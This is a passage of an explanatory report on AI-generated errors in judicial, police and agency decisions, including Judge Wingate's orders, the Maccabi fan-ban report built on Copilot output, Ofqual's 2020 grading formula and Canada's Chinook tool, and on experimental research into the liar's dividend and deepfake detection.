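These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one exposed error can justify a more than twentyfold increase in doubt about the same chambers, even though most of their orders remain sound. Doubt about other judges should rise much less. If the news raises a reader's estimate of the share of careless chambers from 2% to 5%, the chance of a faulty order from another judge only doubles, to 0.6%.

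In Mississippi, the reported fabrications were in the restraining order and its corrected version, but the state also used them to cast doubt on the later injunction in its appeal. A litigant with an older ruling from Judge Wingate could also check it for false citations. That is easy for anyone with access to a legal database, but it's harder to check whether a judge's statement of the facts matches a record of several thousand pages.

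Wingate now has every cited case attached to the final draft, which could help his chambers answer such doubts, but outsiders won't see those attachments unless the court publishes them. Removing the flawed order from the docket made the doubts harder to answer, because readers who can't see exactly what went wrong have to guess whether a different order is likely to have the same problem.

Suspicion can also spread to judges whose rulings contain no known AI errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the February footnote about Judge Rodriguez. The footnote quoted Senator Grassley, who had questioned Wingate and Neals. Engelhardt joined the footnote eight months before he joined the opinion against Wingate.

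### Disciplining judges

Courts already punish lawyers for errors like these. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) describes a reply brief with 21 errors that the Fifth Circuit traced to AI. The judges called the lawyer's answers to their questions "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable". Robinson contrasts such penalties with the Wingate decision, which imposed no sanction.

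An appeals court corrects a trial judge's rulings but does not normally fine the judge. Other judges review complaints about a federal judge's conduct in a separate process, which excludes complaints that a ruling was wrong. Only Congress can remove a federal judge. These limits are meant to let judges decide unpopular cases without fear for their jobs, but they also mean that a judge may face milder consequences than a lawyer for citing the same invented case. Wingate told the courts' administrator that he had taken "appropriate action" over the law clerk's conduct.

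A bill in New York would treat such errors by state judges as misconduct. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November and will push for it in the 2027 session. Judges could still use AI, but if an order contained "fabricated legal authority", meaning laws or cases that do not exist, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate. The commission would decide how much the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey says it would be the first such law in the country. The commission was reviewing the bill and did not comment on its merits.

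The bill has some weaknesses. Its definition covers invented law but apparently not invented facts. Wingate's citation of a nonexistent Fourth Circuit case would then count as misconduct, while the false parties and the four declarations, which were arguably worse, might not. The commission would also have to decide whether an error changed a case's outcome, which is normally a question for an appeals court. After an unpopular ruling, an appeals court might review the decision while the commission threatened the judge's career over the same passage.

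A more practical objection is that judges have more reason to replace an order quietly and call the problem clerical, as Wingate did, if admitting an invented citation exposes them to discipline. The bill could reduce this risk by being more lenient with judges who promptly correct and explain an error, and penalizing those who hide it more heavily. The commission's power to weigh a judge's blame might allow for that, but an explicit rule would give judges a clearer reason to come forward.

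Supporters can answer that judges already had strong reasons to stay silent, and that neither Neals nor Wingate explained the AI use until a senator asked. Federal judges also have life tenure and can ignore criticism more easily than state judges under the commission's authority can. New York's courts already require staff to take a training course before using AI and limit them to approved tools, so a judge there who let material a chatbot made up into an order would usually have had some warning.

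### Whether confidence in the courts fell

No survey appears to have shown that public confidence in the courts fell after any of these events. Grassley wrote that errors like Wingate's raise serious doubts about whether Americans can trust courts to handle their cases carefully. His fear is reasonable, but he offered no data on public trust.

A national poll would probably miss any effect of these orders on confidence in courts. Many people never heard of them, and even *Dobbs* did not eliminate support for the Supreme Court. Confidence also changes with politics, and supporters of the Mississippi law had a reason to dislike Wingate's ruling before anyone mentioned AI.

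Researchers would have a better chance of finding an effect among people who followed the case, such as Mississippi lawyers or litigants in Wingate's other cases. They could ask these people whether they would accept an unfavorable ruling from Wingate, and from other judges in his district. But without answers from before July 2025, they would struggle to separate the effect of the fabricated material from what people already thought of a judge who had been on the bench for four decades.

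## Regulators and agencies whose use of AI was exposed or alleged

A judge signs a ruling, so people know whom to ask about errors in it, but several people and programs may work on an agency's decision, and the official who has to defend it may not know what the others did. England's exam regulator openly used an algorithm and dropped it within days. An English police force denied using AI and then admitted it. Canada's immigration ministry has long denied that a piece of its visa software contains AI, and two US agencies have defended their use of language models.

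### Ofqual and the grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which largely decide who gets into which university. Teachers instead estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, asked Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years.

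The teachers' estimates were too generous for that. They would have given an A or A* to about 38% of A-level entries, compared with about 25% the year before. For most classes, Ofqual therefore ignored the estimates, kept the rankings, and calculated how many of each grade a school should get:

share of pupils who get a grade = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The model used pupils' earlier exam results to predict the share of this year's class (q) and of the school's past classes (p) that would get it. The last term, r, is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

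Suppose 20% of a school's chemistry pupils used to get at least an A, q is 28%, p is 24%, and every pupil's record is complete. The formula gives 24%, or six pupils in a class of 25. The top six in the teacher's ranking get at least an A, and the seventh gets a B even if the teacher had estimated an A*.

Ofqual used the teachers' estimates for classes of five or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. This helped private schools, which have more small classes. The statistical model was fairly simple and had little in common with modern AI.

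Pupils got their results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level estimates, and pupils protested outside the education department. Four days later the government and Ofqual gave way, and each pupil received the teacher's estimate or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

Ofqual disclosed this algorithm itself, consulting on its plans in the spring and publishing the method on results day. But a pupil who asked why she had a B could learn only how earlier pupils at her school had done and how many classmates her teacher had ranked above her. Ofqual's model could not have produced the individual explanations that helped in the German experiment on official letters, because it did not take account of a pupil's work.

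### What the surveys found

Ofqual already ran a yearly survey of teachers, pupils, parents, employers, universities and the public. Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) reports the survey from November and December 2020. GCSEs are the exams that pupils take at about 16. The survey asked about the qualifications in general and then, separately, about that year's. Education Business' *Ofqual releases latest perceptions of qualifications* gives some figures from the previous survey.

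| Share who agreed | In general, previous survey | In general, late 2020 | About 2020 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A levels are trusted | 82% | 82% | 29% |
| A levels are well understood | 59% | 63% | 27% |
| A-level standards are maintained | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| GCSEs are trusted | 74% | 75% | 27% |
| GCSEs are well understood | 62% | 69% | 29% |
| GCSE standards are maintained | 41% | 45% | 21% |

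Trust in that year's A levels was 53 points lower than trust in A levels generally, but general trust had not changed since the previous survey. This is close to what Easton's theory predicts, since specific support collapsed while diffuse support held steady. *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications*, a report on the survey two rounds later, found that overall confidence in GCSEs was also stable.

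The algorithm probably wasn't the only reason for the low ratings of 2020. By the time of the survey, Ofqual had withdrawn the calculated grades wherever they were lower than teachers' estimates, so people were also judging those estimates and the loss of exams. In 2021 teachers set the grades without an algorithm, and people again rated that year's qualifications well below qualifications in general, as Whittaker reported in *Understanding of exams plummets after switch to teacher grades*. The survey's instructions also encouraged a gap between the 2020 and general ratings by reminding people how unusual 2020 had been and telling them to disregard it when rating qualifications in general.

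The share of young people who called A levels trusted qualifications fell from 86% to 80%, while confidence rose among teachers and head teachers. Young people's grades were at stake, so an average across all groups may hide a loss of trust among those a decision hurts. These questions are also all about qualifications, and someone can trust A levels but think badly of the regulator, so the survey can't show what happened to Ofqual's own legitimacy.

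### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

Ofqual never hid its algorithm, whereas the leaders of West Midlands Police did not know that their force had used AI. A police force is not a regulator, but this case is included because three official bodies have investigated it and documented the order of events unusually well.

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv. Three weeks earlier, a safety advisory group convened by the city council had barred the visiting fans, mainly on police advice. The police later gave the group a written report to justify the ban. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

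The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, which oversees policing, asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the match had come from. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) sets out his answers, and Guildford (2026) gave the dates of the search in a letter to the committee.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager asks Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to a commander. |
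| 17 September | The manager reports the result at a planning meeting. |
| 16 October | The advisory group bars the fans. |
| 24 October | The group considers the police report containing the false match. |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", and denies that it came from an AI search. |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. |
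| 9 January | Guildford learns about Copilot. |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise. |

Guildford had also told the police inspectorate that nobody used AI to prepare the report. Another member of the force contradicted him, blaming the error on Copilot and calling it "an AI hallucination", according to the chief inspector's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

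The committee accepted that Guildford did not mean to mislead it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and nobody had told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January. The MPs thought he should have found out for himself after their first question, and wrote of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Guildford could deny AI use honestly and still be wrong, just as a judge could without knowing whether the clerks had used it. A more careful answer in December would have been that he didn't know and would ask, which would have caused him only brief embarrassment.

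### How much the AI mattered

The report with the false match reached the advisory group eight days after the group had barred the fans, so the dates don't support the conclusion that Copilot caused the ban. The group had earlier received a police letter, dated 10 October, that made several questionable claims about violence at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. The Home Affairs Committee understands that some of those claims came from an AI search. The group also intended to consider the ban afresh on 24 October, so the false report could have affected whether the ban stayed.

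Many of the report's errors seem to have been human. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a different match, in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, whereas the Dutch account was that somebody had thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal.

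The MPs' report describes some of the false claims about the fans' behaviour as partly AI-generated, so Copilot may have contributed to more than one of the errors Cooke lists. But he attributes them to confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits a view one already holds. Most of them made the visiting fans look worse. An officer without that bias might have spent a minute looking up the West Ham match.

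The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons on 14 January that she had no confidence in Guildford, the chief constable (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). In the same debate Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, complained that he had twice asked Guildford whether AI was used, and that Guildford had denied it both times. Guildford left the force with a payment of almost £60,000, according to Wood's *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (2026).

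It's hard to say how much the denials contributed to this. The inspectorate's findings, published on the day of Mahmood's statement, also covered lost notes, poor handling of intelligence and a failure to consult local Jewish representatives before the ban. An admission in December would not have removed any of those findings. But the false denials gave MPs a second complaint about his own conduct, which was much easier to explain than the workings of a police intelligence unit.

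The committee found that the force had badly damaged its relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. It based this finding on what members of the community told it, not on a survey, and it blamed the damage on the force's failure to consult them rather than on Copilot.

### Chinook, the visa software

The suspicion in the police case turned out to be right, but Canada's immigration ministry, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has spent years disputing a similar one. Since 2018 its officers have used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visas and for work and study permits. Applicants did not know about it. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* describes how court documents revealed the tool and its ability to suggest standard text for refusal letters. Lawyers pointed out that refusals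 had increased after officers began using it (Hemmadi, 2022).

IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) gives the ministry's side. Chinook takes information spread over many screens in the main case system and shows it in one view. Officers can enter keywords that flag a concern or an application that needs a quick answer. The ministry says that the tool contains no AI or decision-making algorithm, and that an officer reads the application and decides.

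If that is accurate, Chinook is not AI by any usual definition. The International Bar Association's article *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* suggests calling it decision support. But the lawyers' worry doesn't depend on the label. A December 2020 study found that Chinook made officers 18% to 30% more efficient, partly because they spent less time reviewing each application. The ministry says the reviews are just as thorough, but the efficiency figure can't show that, because it measures speed and not whether the decisions were right. The higher refusal rates don't show that reviews became less thorough either, since the applicants or the policy may also have changed.

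The ministry's denial also covers only Chinook. In an answer to Parliament published by openparliament.ca (2024), it said that it uses AI and other analytics elsewhere to sort applications, approve routine ones and flag risks for an officer to investigate. By 2026 its standard position, stated in IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), was that its tools never refuse anyone. An applicant who wrongly believes that Chinook uses AI could therefore still be right that AI had some part in her case.

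### *Haghshenas v. Canada*

The best-known court challenge came from Haghshenas. An officer at the Ankara visa post had refused him a work permit, doubting that he would leave Canada when it expired. According to CILA, a Canadian immigration lawyers' association, he argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook.

Justice Brown of the Federal Court rejected this argument in 2023. He found that an officer had made the decision. The court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable, and that did not depend on whether the officer had used AI. He wrote that holding otherwise would put process above substance.

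The ministry won, but Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the material, which the ministry denies. Law firms then spread the idea. A bulletin from a large Canadian firm, Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), announced that the court had affirmed the assistance of AI in administrative decisions. BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* went further. In its note, IRCC complains that several rulings have linked Chinook to AI despite the ministry's public statements. Arguing that the use of AI would not matter can be a sound legal defence and still leave readers believing that the agency used it.

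Most later rulings have taken the same approach. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* notes that the court in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) held that using algorithms or AI is not in itself unfair. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a case in which the court dismissed an applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence".

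Applicants will find such evidence hard to get. Chinook does not store data, which the ministry says protects privacy. In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, the Chinook spreadsheets were missing from the court record because nobody had kept them. The judge left open whether that was acceptable. After *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology. A court can reasonably demand proof from the person who makes an accusation, but that demand is less reasonable when the other side had the proof and deleted it.

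### What a duty to give reasons can do

Brown's approach relies almost entirely on the agency's written reasons. Its advantage is that nobody has to find out who or what drafted them. If an officer refuses a student for lack of money when the file contains a bank statement showing ample funds, the refusal is unreasonable whether the reasons came from the officer, a template or a chatbot.

In a Canadian case from November 2026, the Federal Court faulted a decision to take away the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016 (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). The adjudicator had relied on a citation to a nonexistent source, which the judge said undermined the decision. Readers may well suspect that a language model produced the citation. As in the Jeanniot arbitration, nobody had to prove that AI was used, because anyone could check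 whether the source existed.

Written reasons offer less protection against a decision that nobody really considered. Standard phrases can be true of an applicant by luck, and a language model can write a plausible justification for either outcome. A court that reads only the reasons would uphold such a decision. The applicant would still have a grievance because she wanted someone to consider her case, and Tyler's work on procedural justice suggests that this grievance would affect how she sees the ministry. The appeals court in Argentina took a similar complaint seriously when it annulled Judge Richeri's verdict.

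### Drug reviews and transport rules in the United States

American regulators have begun to use language models for work where a mistake could affect millions of people. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold, gave its staff a language model called Elsa. The agency said Elsa would help with tasks such as summarising side-effect reports and comparing drug labels. The next month CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones.

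Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, replied that he hadn't heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. CNN did not identify any drug that the FDA had approved or refused because of an invented study. But because use was voluntary, a company whose drug the FDA turns down has no easy way of knowing whether its reviewer used Elsa.

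ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. The argument for the plan is that it would save time, since a rule can take years and Gemini can produce a draft in minutes. The department's top lawyer reportedly told colleagues that the rules did not need to be perfect, only "good enough". Some staff were alarmed because such rules help keep aircraft and pipelines safe.

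US law gives the public a defence that visa applicants lack. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its final choice. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned this same department's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the department had not adequately explained the decision. A badly reasoned rule drafted by Gemini could be challenged on the same grounds. That protects people only if officials understand the draft well enough to answer the comments themselves, without relying on Gemini.

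In both agencies the criticism came mainly from employees, who are well placed to spot mistakes. But their complaints don't show whether patients, companies and travellers accept the agencies' decisions.

### Blaming the algorithm

When a program goes wrong, the officials responsible can blame it. In August 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But the formula had done roughly what Williamson asked for, which was to keep grades in line with earlier years. That required giving some pupils lower grades than their teachers had estimated. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs a week later that the regulator had first advised holding exams in some form, and that ministers had decided against it.

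Ministers may have benefited from the phrase. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant, while Williamson stayed in his post for another year. But politicians often outlast their officials in a scandal, whether or not an algorithm is involved, so one case can't show that the excuse worked.

Blaming Copilot did not work for the police. It explained the West Ham match, but people then asked why no one had checked the output. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, said that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford and a senior officer allegedly failed to make sure that the report was accurate. The watchdog has not decided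 whether any of them has a case to answer, but the software's error would not be a defence to these allegations.

Blaming the algorithm is even riskier for an agency that expects to end up in court. Canada's ministry won *Haghshenas* because it could say that an officer had made the decision. An official who blames the algorithm gives up that defence and gives the person challenging the decision an argument they would otherwise have struggled to prove.

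## The liar's dividend: dismissing real evidence as fake

West Midlands Police truthfully blamed Copilot for a made-up football match, but liars can blame AI too. A politician caught on video can say that AI made the video, and that claim becomes more believable as the public learns how good fakes can be. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. They were writing about deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings that AI has generated or altered. The liar doesn't need to produce a deepfake, as long as listeners know that somebody could have made one.

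### Five experiments on real scandals

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the first experiments on whether falsely dismissing real evidence as fake works. They surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022. The studies used real scandals involving four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made offensive or embarrassing remarks and had since left office. Most participants read about the remark, but in two of the studies some watched the original clip instead.

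Participants then read either a randomly chosen response written by the researchers or no response. Two of the responses called the story false, and each was based on a different theory of why the lie might work. Williamson quotes both in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. In one, the politician said that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". Schiff and colleagues call this informational uncertainty, in which people who can't tell what is true may give the politician the benefit of the doubt. In the other, the politician said that opponents would say anything to cause harm and that true supporters knew better. The researchers call this oppositional rallying, and expected it to work mainly on the politician's own party.

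Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much the combined score differed, in standard deviations, from the score for a politician who said nothing.

| Evidence of the scandal | Informational uncertainty | Oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
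| Text, four studies combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

In February 2021, 44% of people who read about the scandal without any response from the politician said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a short statement claiming the story was false, the figure was 32% to 34%. In the November 2022 repeat, the statement reduced the figure from 58% to about 49%. These effects are small by the usual convention, but they came from a single short statement.

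The experiments are better evidence that the lie works than of why it works. The rallying message, which blames opponents, raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party, as expected, but also by 0.17 in the opposing party. Independents were no more susceptible to the uncertainty message than the politician's own party was. Only one study included a clear question about whether the politician had really made the remark. The two messages had almost the same effect in that study, lowering belief from 44% to 36% with the uncertainty message and to 35% with the rallying message. Three of the other studies used a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief.

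### Lying, denying and apologising

A politician who calls a story fake is also denying it, and an ordinary denial might work just as well. Schiff and colleagues tested this in October 2021 with 2,996 people, who all read a text account of a scandal. Compared with an apology, the uncertainty message raised support by 0.10 standard deviations, and a plain denial that did not mention misinformation raised it by 0.05. The effect of the plain denial could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two messages.

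This result fits poorly with Chesney and Citron's idea. If the dividend comes from public awareness of convincing fakes, a politician who mentions fakes should do better than one who says only "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars in the past may have gained just as much. They also suggest that plain denials may have become more effective because people now think of fakes without being reminded, but their experiment could not test that. So far the evidence shows that lying about a written report works better for a politician than silence or an apology, but not whether AI has made lying more rewarding.

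Fact-checking may remove the benefit. In one study, when participants read the uncertainty message and then a statement that the politician's claim was false, their support was about the same as for a politician who had stayed silent. But the message alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison, so there was little gain to reverse. The correction also came immediately, whereas a real one may come days later and reach fewer people.

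### When the evidence is a video

Dismissing real evidence as fake worked much less well against video than against text, although the idea of the liar's dividend began with fears about deepfakes. The gap between text and video in February 2021 was barely statistically significant, and it may come partly from the wording. Politicians facing a written report said the story was false, while those facing a video said it was a deepfake, which implies that someone made the effort to fabricate it.

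By November 2022, blaming opponents had some effect even against video evidence. More people knew about deepfakes, and the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. But the study also used a different survey platform and took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong. Any of these could explain the change.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39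 and 4.07 on average, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. This is a large effect (d of about 1).

The comparison with an apology may overstate how well the lie works. An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, so much of the gap could come from the harm done by confessing. Nobody in the experiment saw a politician who stayed silent, which was the comparison in which Schiff and colleagues had found little or no effect for video. People who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, but Grohmann and colleagues estimate that this doubt explains only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. Most of the participants were students, and none could vote for either politician.

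Both sets of experiments predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated them since. The clips in these experiments are genuine, so better generators would affect the results only by making viewers more willing to believe that a genuine clip is fake. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) gives some idea of how hard it has become to tell real clips from generated ones. Its 87 participants watched 36 short silent clips, half of them real. They judged 64% of the real clips to be real, but also 57% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They judged real footage of natural scenery to be real only 48% of the time.

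Viewers in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues were poor at telling AI-generated clips from real ones. They answered "AI-generated" about 47% of the time when half of the clips were, so the averages don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers tend to assume AI made what they see. A politician who calls a real clip fake may therefore face fewer people who can confidently disagree, but whether viewers would then support the politician is untested.

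### Warnings that make people doubt real footage

Public warnings about deepfakes could help liars by making people suspicious of everything. Schiff and her co-authors concede in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that raising awareness of deepfakes can increase distrust.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor, posing as a politician, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half a deepfake version. Some also saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

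Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among those who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who watched the real recording. It made people more suspicious without making them any better at spotting the fake.

The second experiment used a real 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew his party, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also cut by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

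Because the warning appeared directly above the video, some participants may have taken it as a hint about that clip. News reports about deepfakes seldom appear alongside the footage that people watch next. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a general warning that was not attached to any one item. In November 2023, the researchers showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how people can use AI to make political disinformation. All participants then judged whether eight news items, half of them AI-generated, showed events that had really happened.

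The video raised the odds that people called an item fake by about 16%, for genuine and false items alike, and did not help them tell the two apart. Even this small effect is uncertain, because the analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which tends to make a result look more reliable than it is. When the researchers gave each person a single suspicion score, the groups did not clearly differ. General publicity about AI fakes may therefore do much less harm than a warning beside the evidence.

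Practical training seems to work better than a warning. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that practical tips helped people identify deepfakes. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, also checked whether training made people doubt real images. They compared five kinds of training with no training, first in 1,112 Americans and then in another 561. The table shows the percentage of images each group judged correctly.

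| Training | Fakes, first study | Real images, first study | Fakes, second study | Real images, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
| Written tips | 68.8 | 83.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Tips with example images | 74.3 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Game of spotting errors | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0 | 84.3 | 69.2 | 85.0 |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 80.2 |

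Tips with example images worked best, raising the detection of fakes by about 13 percentage points in both studies. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training did not make people more sceptical of real images, except for the game in the second study. But their statistical test for this was inconclusive, and the data from the first study were compatible with a loss of up to 9 points in recognising real images among people given the tips with example images.

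The gains had also mostly faded two weeks later, although in the second study people who had seen the example images still did better. The tips taught people to look for errors such as extra fingers and impossible reflections, so they will help less as generators stop making those errors.

### Calling evidence fake in court

A defendant has the same reason as a politician to call a damaging recording fake, but has to persuade a court. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a video must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the video is what the party says it is. Testimony from the person who filmed it is often enough. The jury then decides how much weight to give the video.

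Judges have shown little patience with the bare suggestion that a recording might be a deepfake. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, the victim's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember making them and that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. In a tentative ruling in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public. She ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

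The online encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend* describes a similar attempt by the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The lawyer argued that AI might have generated evidence against Reffitt. The jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022.

These failures may give a misleading picture, because a successful challenge can leave no ruling. A prosecutor might drop a doubtful video, for example, or a claimant might settle for less. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, argues that calling evidence fake can be useful even if it never convinces the judges. A commander who appears in a recording giving an unlawful order can say that someone cloned his voice. This takes him no effort, while the prosecution may have to find the original file, trace who handled it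 and pay an expert.

Some challenges are also justified. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised its use. They also tested how well people detect more ordinary fake evidence, such as photographs of damaged cars, spoiled food and faulty products. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but no better than chance on images from the two best generators. Judges and jurors who rely on their eyes alone will probably do little better.

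Tan and colleagues gave the same task to four AI models. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators. If a court had 100 disputed photographs, half real and half from that generator, a model with this average performance would call all 50 real photographs real, along with about 47 of the fakes. A photograph that passed would have only about a 52% chance of being real, barely up from 50% before the test. An honest party therefore could not use such a model to refute a false claim that a real photograph is fake, though a liar could not count on it to support that claim.

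US rule-makers have considered how much a party should have to show before a court investigates a claim of fakery. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence drafted a rule, 901(c), under which a party calling an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. If that party succeeded, the party offering the item would have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The committee decided to hold the draft in reserve rather than propose it.

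The committee did propose a different rule, 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule covers evidence that a party openly presents as a machine's output, such as a program's analysis of a crash, so it would not address a defendant's claim that a real video is fake.

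The first step of the 901(c) draft would stop a lawyer from forcing an inquiry just by pointing out that deepfakes exist. It could also hurt someone who faces a deepfake and can't afford an expert to expose it. A court could reduce that risk by accepting simpler evidence, such as proof that the person in the video was somewhere else.

Schiff and colleagues measured support for politicians, so their results can't show how often the tactic would sway a jury. Jurors hear from both sides and see evidence about where a recording came from, which should weaken a false claim. But a criminal defendant needs only a reasonable doubt, so even a small effect on one or two jurors could matter. The results are even less direct evidence about a court's legitimacy. A defendant's family who believe that a conviction rests on a fake video may reject the verdict as unfair, but that is an inference from research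 on procedural justice.

### When officials dismiss or misjudge real records

People in power can use the same excuse to avoid explaining what they or their staff did. In September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although the White House had already told journalists that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

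Trump may have been mistaken rather than lying, and very little was at stake. But he and his staff had given the public incompatible accounts. If officials gave conflicting accounts of footage of a police shooting, people would have more reason to doubt any official statement about what a recording showed. No survey has measured whether the White House lost trust over the bag.

The closest evidence on institutions is about the news media. Schiff and colleagues found no sign that a politician's false claim of misinformation lowered trust in the media, which was already low, compared with staying silent. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but this may be because an apology raises trust by confirming that the reporting was right. A single lie may therefore help the liar without doing much damage to whoever published the evidence. Trust in a court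 or police force could respond differently, especially after many such claims, and the experiments tested only one at a time.

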